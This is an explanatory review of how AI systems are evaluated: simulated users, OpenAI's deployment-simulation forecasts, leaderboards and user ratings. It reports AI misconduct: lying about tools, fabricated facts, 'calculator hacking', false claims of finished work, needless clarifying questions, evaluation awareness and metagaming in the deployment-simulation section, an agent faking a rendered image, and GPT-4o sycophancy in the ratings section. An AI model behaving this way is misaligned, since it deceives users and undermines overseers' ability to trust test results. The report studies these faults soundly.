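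Even that result depends on making models choose from five options. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in cases written by clinicians. The paper argues that a test's format can change how often a model appears to fail, and that researchers should measure this effect. It also warns against simply concluding that models do better when the conversation is natural.

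Some experiments have found large benefits from AI help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were.

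Medical students don't always benefit from using a model, even though they know which symptoms to mention. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small pilot trial, found that access to a model made teams of students neither faster nor more accurate in simulated emergencies. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. Members of the teams with the model talked to each other less and often deferred to it, and observers suspected that poorly worded prompts contributed. The benefit seems to depend on the task and the setting as well as on the user's knowledge, so a developer can't assume that a gain in one medical experiment will appear in another.

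### How simulated users work

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers replace the person with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user's part. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) distinguishes between instructing an ordinary model to play a role and training a model on what real people wrote. The simulated user exchanges messages with the model being tested until it gets an answer or gives up.

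Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in each medical case, telling it to act as someone without medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages short. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. This was closer to people's results than the 94.9% the models scored alone, but still far higher than what people achieved. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, which was no closer to people's results than the models' score alone.

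The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results were also a poor predictor of which cases people would find difficult. When simulated patients did 10 points better on a case at choosing the course of action, people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results.

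Training on real conversations can help a model simulate users. Chang and colleagues split each ChatBench conversation into examples that required GPT-4o to produce the user's first message, next message or final answer. They trained it on conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. The table compares its forecasts of users' accuracy with two alternatives, with average error in percentage points.

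| Forecast from | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| A simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| The same simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

Before training, the simulated user greatly overestimated how well people would do because it didn't make their mistakes. Its correlations were lower than those from testing the model alone, so adding it would have given a developer a worse forecast. Training improved it a lot, but for Llama the correlation was still only slightly higher than the one from the model alone. The training and test questions also came from the same experiment, with the same two chatbots, so these results don't show whether the trained simulator would work for a new model or for a task such as writing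 a letter.

### Comparing simulated users with people

Several studies from 2026 gave people and simulated users the same tasks. Two of them used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an agent that handles customer-service requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were easier to serve because they tended to give all the details at once and stay polite. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give the order number only when the agent asks for it. Short messages made up 29.0% of those people sent, compared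 with 1.0% of those GPT-4o sent as a simulated customer.

Using a more capable model to play the customer didn't reliably make the customer more lifelike. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people also failed to match real people. The agent succeeded less often with them than with real people, apparently because these models were bad at following the task instructions. Zhou's team also rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall resemblance to people got worse. The experiment covered only 50 tasks, so better instructions may still work.

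The study also raises doubts about the benchmark's scoring rule, which checks whether the agent left the company's database in exactly the expected state. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule marked as failures, and they judged 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. People's judgements aren't necessarily right, since a customer may be wrong about whether a refund went through, and some of the benchmark's tasks have known faults. But even a simulator that perfectly predicted the benchmark score would leave much of this disagreement unexplained.

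In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the customer. They used GPT-4o as the agent throughout and changed only the simulator, and the success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could therefore report an improvement of about 9 points by switching simulators, without changing the product.

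They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks, chosen to range from tasks the agent always failed with simulated customers to tasks it always completed. With Americans, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and on 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. The researchers had sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, so some of the difference from the simulated rates would probably appear even if they reran the simulation. Among Americans, the typical gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% of the time, compared with 50.6%), which a test with only simulated customers would not have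 shown.

Simulated users seem more reliable for ranking models than for predicting what a particular person will think. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o also played a simulated twin of each person, based on a profile the person had supplied two years earlier. The twins ranked the models in broadly the same order as people did, but they agreed with people's individual judgements much less than people agreed with themselves. The twins also chose different topics and were more influenced by where a model appeared on the screen.

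Newer simulators still have some of these problems. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the chatbot had clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user believed. People who replied pushed back after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot seemed factually correct, and sometimes argued against the belief it was supposed to hold. That would distort a test of whether a chatbot gives in to a stubborn user who is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 adjusted to disagreement about as much as people did, but pushed back roughly twice as often. Language models labelled all the replies, so the exact rates are uncertain.

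Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents cheaply, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Huang's results suggest that researchers should repeat this check whenever the simulator changes. In Huang's study, a second GPT model, Sol 6.1, responded more to disagreement than Luna did, but its overall rate of pushback was even further from people's.

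## Forecasts made from real user traffic

Simulated users often behave unlike the people they stand in for. A developer whose product already has users can avoid this problem by keeping what real people wrote and replacing only the model's reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced this method in June. It is called *deployment simulation*, and it forecasts how often a model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compare the forecasts with how three ChatGPT models behaved in use.

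### How the simulation works

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list and fix the instructions for the *model graders*, which are language models that score another model's answers. The graders then count how often each fault occurs, and that rate is the forecast.
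5. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the two rates.

Suppose the graders find an invented search result in 20 of 100,000 simulated replies, so the forecast is 20 per 100,000. If the real rate turns out to be 30 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5, which is also the median error OpenAI reports across its forecasts.

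Each simulation stops after one reply, so it leaves out how a user would respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### The conversations and the faults

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

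The researchers left out users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Conversations with attached files are missing because the researchers' system couldn't process them. The forecasts therefore apply to ordinary chats and provide little information about requests such as summarizing an uploaded contract.

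The graders looked for 20 faults. Eleven concern content or conduct that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the chatbot. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty. For example, a model may claim to have finished a task when it hasn't, or to be working in the background when it isn't. One fault, "confirmation hacking", is asking needless questions instead of doing the task.

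The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from old data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

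Before a release, a developer wants to know at least whether each fault will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a test that could suggest an answer, made up of real requests on which earlier models had misbehaved. The company uses it in launch decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that error rates on such a test don't represent average traffic, because the requests are deliberately difficult. But a new model that does worse on them than the old one might also do worse in everyday use.

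In only 13 comparable cases did a fault's real rate change by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the 13 cases concerned extremist content. The difficult prompts had caught none from either the old or the new model, so they gave no direction and counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 20 faults, including those that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation was right about 84% of the changes of this size.

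The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models. Williams and colleagues calculated this on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 per 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. A high correlation is fairly easy to get because some faults are always about a hundred times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that simply repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

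The formal test for GPT-5.4 gave a similar result. The team scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of faults they later observed. The simulation did better than an assumption of no change on 11 of the 20 faults, but it did not do better on average (p = 0.66). These are some of the rates, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
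| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which anyone who assumed no change would have missed. It also suggested that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

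Williams and colleagues point out that the method works best on large changes, which matter most. The simulation came closer than the no-change assumption on eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine that changed less. Before release, however, a developer has to decide whether to believe a predicted change without knowing which rates will actually change. Going by the published rates, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 implied that the rates of eight faults would change by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's real rates, but three of the eight moved in the opposite direction.

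Part of the trouble is that the simulation consistently overestimates or underestimates the rates of some faults. The team reduced this problem in the directional test by comparing two simulated rates, one for each model. A developer could do the same and trust the direction of a change more than its size.

The simulation also forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did for six of the nine faults that both covered. The team had converted scores on the prompts into forecast rates using the relationship between scores and real-use rates in earlier models. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in this conversion and a wrong figure for one of GPT-5.2's rates, both of which had made the simulation look better. With the corrections, its advantage over the difficult prompts is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers say nobody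 should treat this result as confirmation.

### The largest error

In *calculator hacking*, a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Based on the forecast, a developer would have expected a sharp drop from GPT-5.2's actual rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

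Such an error can arise because the simulation differs from the real product or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. The model and the conversations then matched those in real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. The researchers also compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of using older conversations.

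The two errors multiply, and they can offset each other. If the simulation halves the rate of a fault and the older conversations raise it by 50%, the forecast will be 75% of the true rate (0.5 × 1.5). That forecast looks good, but fixing only one error would make it less accurate.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect simulation. If so, engineering could remove most of the worst errors, but they have not yet shown this with forecasts for another model.

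Forecasts from old conversations may be less reliable after a bigger change to the product. The GPT-5 models followed one another within months and did much the same things, but a model with a new tool could attract requests that no earlier conversation contains. While one model was in use, the rates of most faults varied from week to week, typically by more than they changed between one model and the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions at the time, so users may not have caused all of that variation. The researchers now think it may be better to use only the most recent conversations.

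### New faults and rare ones

Developers can't use a fixed list of faults to predict one that nobody has thought of. The automated audit is meant to find such faults. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running the audit on a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the fault was fairly common.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the researchers conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. Their conclusion depends on the audit detecting any fault that appears at least ten times in the sample, and finding calculator hacking can't establish that it does.

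Rare failures are harder to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily, but a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which serious failures are likely, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. This requires some idea of which conversations those are. It also won't help if the failure depends on an ability that earlier models lacked, since no old conversation would bring it out. OpenAI therefore still uses specialists and difficult prompts to look for rare, severe failures.

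### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. It matters because a model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Researchers at OpenAI report that this awareness has already affected the results of some tests of whether models behave as intended.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee it.

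| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model says it is in a test of its behaviour | 1.20% to 26.8%, in such tests only | 0.018% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same percentage as for real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated and real rates differed by at most a factor of 2.6.

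The detector seems to have relied largely on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The comparison also mixes the effect of testing with the effect of subject matter. Several of the traditional tests were coding tasks, but the real conversations excluded Codex, where people do most of their serious coding. Some genuine coding requests might also look like tests.

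A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily think about being tested while it works, so the 98.9% figure doesn't mean that nearly every test result is distorted. Metagaming in the model's own reasoning is better evidence of a problem. It appeared in more than 60% of runs in tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, and graders judged that it affected the model's decisions more often there than in simulated conversations.

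The simulation probably looked more natural in this experiment than it would before a release, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model would have to continue a conversation that an older model had started, and it might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

The problem has grown with newer models. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra before its release, thought this limited what it could conclude from the results.

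### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to other software, and each call can depend on files that have since changed. If researchers let an unreleased model work on live systems, it could cause the damage they are trying to predict.

The OpenAI team therefore had another language model invent the results of these calls, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The model inventing the results could look at the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of earlier tool calls and their results. It also had read-only access to online services.

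To check the realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about what guessing would produce. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates when it repeated its own sessions, although this is an easier task than forecasting a new model's behaviour. OpenAI later used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

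Companies that build products on other firms' models face the same difficulty. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before releasing a new version. Any tool that could change a customer's account returns a made-up response in the right format. Nubank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and has caught agents that failed to call their tools properly. But the simulations can't reveal a slow or faulty banking system behind the tools, so Nubank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

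### What outsiders can do with public chats

Independent researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, could be used instead. They had three GPT-5 models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared how often each fault appeared with how often it appeared in real use. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have more of a given fault, compared with 50% for guessing.

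Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones. They call the forecasts surprisingly accurate, which is fair given that the chats were up to three years old. But the forecasts are still very rough for making a decision about a particular fault. About 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so with a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110.

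The forecasts were worst for six faults that mostly arise when models use tools or carry out long tasks. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. WildChat has few conversations involving either. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which can show that it had identified a statement as false. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for the dishonesty faults from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for judgments of whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

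Public chats are probably most useful for comparing models from different companies, because companies can't share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 check each reply for problems. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up.

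An OpenAI model judged OpenAI's models against competitors, and it may have favoured replies that follow OpenAI's policies. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also from OpenAI. An outside group could easily repeat the comparison with judges from several companies.

### Privacy and access

The most accurate forecasts use people's private conversations. OpenAI says it automatically removed names and other identifying details before the analysis, and it published only overall rates. To protect privacy, the forecasts also exclude temporary chats and conversations from people who refuse to share their data, so faults in those conversations aren't counted. These users may be discussing more sensitive things than others.

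Developers can't replay conversations they haven't kept, so forecasts for customers whose data isn't retained have to come from other people's requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, eligible business customers can use the model without the company retaining their data.

OpenAI chose the conversations, the faults and the graders, and only OpenAI can check the resulting rates. Registering forecasts in advance stops a company from quietly revising them after it sees the outcomes, but it doesn't let anyone else confirm those outcomes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep but secure access to AI companies, so that they can verify safety claims without making confidential material public. An auditor with such access could rerun the graders on a sample of real conversations, or add faults that the company had left out.

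### Whether the user got what they wanted

The 20 faults cover only a few ways of failing to help, such as confirmation hacking and falsely claiming to have finished the work. Most users would also object to several of the others, such as invented facts. But a reply can be honest, polite and harmless without being useful. If a new model gave vague advice twice as often as the old one, all 20 forecasts could be perfect and the developer would still have no warning.

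Users and developers sometimes want opposite things. When someone asks for help with a violent crime, OpenAI counts compliance as a fault and refusal as good behaviour. It has good reason to, but this means the rates measure whether a model follows the developer's rules. A user who wanted explicit fiction would score many of the same replies the opposite way.

OpenAI notes that the method could forecast any property of a model's behaviour, so a developer could also use it to forecast helpfulness. This would work well for some requests. For example, if a user asks for a French translation, a grader can judge from the text whether the new model's translation is good.

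Forecasting is much harder when success depends on what the user does next. Suppose a customer asks the tax assistant for a letter to get a penalty cancelled. The old model wrote a letter, and the customer replied that it sounded too aggressive. In the simulation, a new model writes a different letter, so that complaint no longer applies. The customer has never seen the new letter, so the developer doesn't know whether they would have liked it and has no rating to look up. The tax office never received it either, so there is no decision on the penalty.

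A grader could estimate whether the new letter would succeed, but it would apply the developer's idea of a good letter, as in any other test. Checking the forecast after release wouldn't reveal a bad standard, because the same grader scores the real conversations. If it gives high scores to long, formal letters that the tax office ignores, the predicted and measured success rates could still match exactly.

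Tests that developers build from real users' requests therefore work well against unrepresentative tasks and partly correct unrealistic conditions. They don't change the choice of criterion.

### Tests built from paid work

Another way to find realistic tasks is to collect work that someone has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, data analysis and video games. A typical one had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

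For each project, the AI agent receives the written brief and the files the freelancer worked from. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The researchers first tried detailed scoring rules for each project, but found that work could satisfy every rule and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They switched to a single overall judgement with a written explanation, and report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. Chance could explain much of this agreement, because nearly all the early work failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

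In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By the middle of 2026, the figure was 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that run the index. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Changes in the test conditions explain some of this rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Agents in the mid-2026 tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Better models also explain some of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the first improvements to the conditions, and Anthropic's table gives 17.9% for Fable 5.2's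 immediate predecessor.

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

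The source of the tasks also has a large effect on the score. Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other tests of professional work, for which experts invented the tasks. In February 2026, the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 74% on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. The tests also differ in subject and scoring, so the differences in score don't measure the effect of real tasks alone. A headline that AI can do some percentage of "real work" means little unless it names the test.

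Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out much of what freelancers do. It excludes projects that require talking to the client, and projects that take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. The freelancer who had finished each job supplied the brief, and reviewers asked for anything missing. Brand and Burnham observe that real work often involves a long exchange in which the client's goals become clear. The index therefore measures how well an agent carries out complete instructions, without testing whether it can find out what a client wants.

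The clients don't judge the results. In one project, a client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. An evaluator can check the stone, the metal and the quality of the 3D model against the brief, but can't know if the client cared most about a detail of the old ring that the brief didn't mention.

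## What users' ratings, choices and interviews reveal

The simplest way for AI companies to find out what users want is to ask them. Companies also have records of what users chose and how they rated individual answers. These sources often conflict, partly because "what users want" has several meanings.

### Four meanings of what users want

| Meaning | How companies measure it | How it can mislead |
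|---|---|---|
| What users say they want | Interviews and surveys | People can't always put their needs into words |
| What they choose | Return visits, time spent, choice of product | People sometimes act on impulse or habit |
| What they approve of at the moment | Thumbs-up ratings, votes between two answers | People rate an answer before they know whether it worked |
| What they endorse later | Follow-up questions after days or weeks | Few people reply, and luck affects how they see the result |

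Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and asks a chatbot to help her reply. She would tell an interviewer that she wants honest advice from AI, but she keeps going back to the chatbot that takes her side. She gives a thumbs-up to the cutting message it drafts, sends it, and regrets it a week later. Her repeat visits and her rating suggest that she is satisfied, but the interview and a follow-up question would suggest that she isn't.

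### How people can use a product more and benefit less

Companies have long treated heavy use as a sign that people like a product. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. It compares the company to a host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

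In their model, a person looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. The person has a reflective side, which weighs up whether to stay, and an impulsive side, which just wants the next item. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, the person gets nothing more from the items but can't leave until the impulsive side lets go, and after each item it holds on with probability p. The average number of items per visit is:

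1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The average net benefit to the reflective side is:

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.5 and the impulsive side has no influence (p = 0), the person looks at two items on average and gets a net benefit of 2. The company can lengthen visits by offering items that stay interesting for longer, which raises q, or items that are harder to stop looking at, which raises p.

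| Average visit | Net benefit when q rises (p = 0) | Net benefit when p rises (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 items | 2 | 2 |
| 3 items | 3 | 1 |
| 4 items | 4 | 0 |

A company that measures only how long visits last can't tell which column it is in. If p rises any further, a visit does the person more harm than good. People who realise this stop coming, so the company sees use climb steadily and then collapse.

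The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that items that are hard to resist may be more valuable too, in which case both use and benefit rise for a while. They wrote about social media, whereas a chatbot session may run long simply because the first few answers were wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025 OpenAI trained a model partly on users' ratings and had to withdraw it within days, although ratings seem safer than time spent because they at least express the user's opinion. The model was an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI began releasing it on April 24. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring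 the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks an update made ChatGPT more flattering. In the last stage of training, a model writes replies, the developer's software scores them on several measures, and the model learns to write replies that score higher. For this update, OpenAI added a measure based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this measure, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

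None of the automated tests that OpenAI used for release decisions measured flattery, so they missed the problem. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers, and their patterns of use. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then checked it partly by counting them, so a model that had learned to please people too much would have done well in that trial.

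Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. The company gave more weight to the good results from tests and users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could block a release even when user comparisons looked good. It promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early and comment. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

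User feedback was also one of the reasons OpenAI withdrew the update. So the case shows only that the ratings and comparisons OpenAI relied on before the release didn't reveal the flattery, not that users can't recognise it.

### High ratings for conversations that may reduce autonomy

The GPT-4o update affected one model for a few days. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar conflict in ordinary use of Claude. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations without reading them. They looked for conversations that might leave someone with false beliefs, or in which someone let Claude make a moral judgement or personal decision for them. In one pattern, people asked what to say to a romantic interest, sent Claude's wording almost unchanged, and came back for the next message.

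The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 others that had received ratings between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were well below average, however, when there were signs that people had actually acted on Claude's words or judgements in a way that didn't reflect their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". When there were signs that people had come to believe something false, ratings were still above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

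The low ratings are partly due to how these cases were identified, since regret was one of the signs used. The high ratings are also hard to interpret, because people choose whether to rate a conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. They may have liked the conversation for another reason, such as getting help with a painful problem.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment that compared people who received flattering answers about a conflict with people who received less flattering ones. The first group rated their answers higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. A company that chose between the two versions by ratings or return visits would choose the flattering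 one.

### What preference leaderboards measure

Public leaderboards collect the same kind of momentary opinion on a much larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". A statistical method turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another would win about 64% of the votes between them that have a winner.

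These votes have advantages over developers' tests. Visitors write their own requests, and they can't favour a company they like because they don't see the names until they have voted. But they usually vote before using the answer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that such votes tend to reward answers that seem helpful and do less to ensure that answers are correct, honest or safe.

Presentation is one reason an answer may seem helpful. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government, where Zilinskas works. After allowing for which model wrote each answer, they estimated that having more bold text than the other answer (by one standard deviation) was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and a more varied vocabulary with 17% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, that would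 raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54% respectively.

These effects are small for a single vote, but they add up when a model formats all its answers the same way. After the researchers adjusted for formatting, length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places, and Mistral Large fell 33.

Adjusting the ranking for length and formatting may remove some real quality, because bold text can help a reader find the main point and a longer answer may be more complete. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the adjusted ranking as the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measures ability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side.

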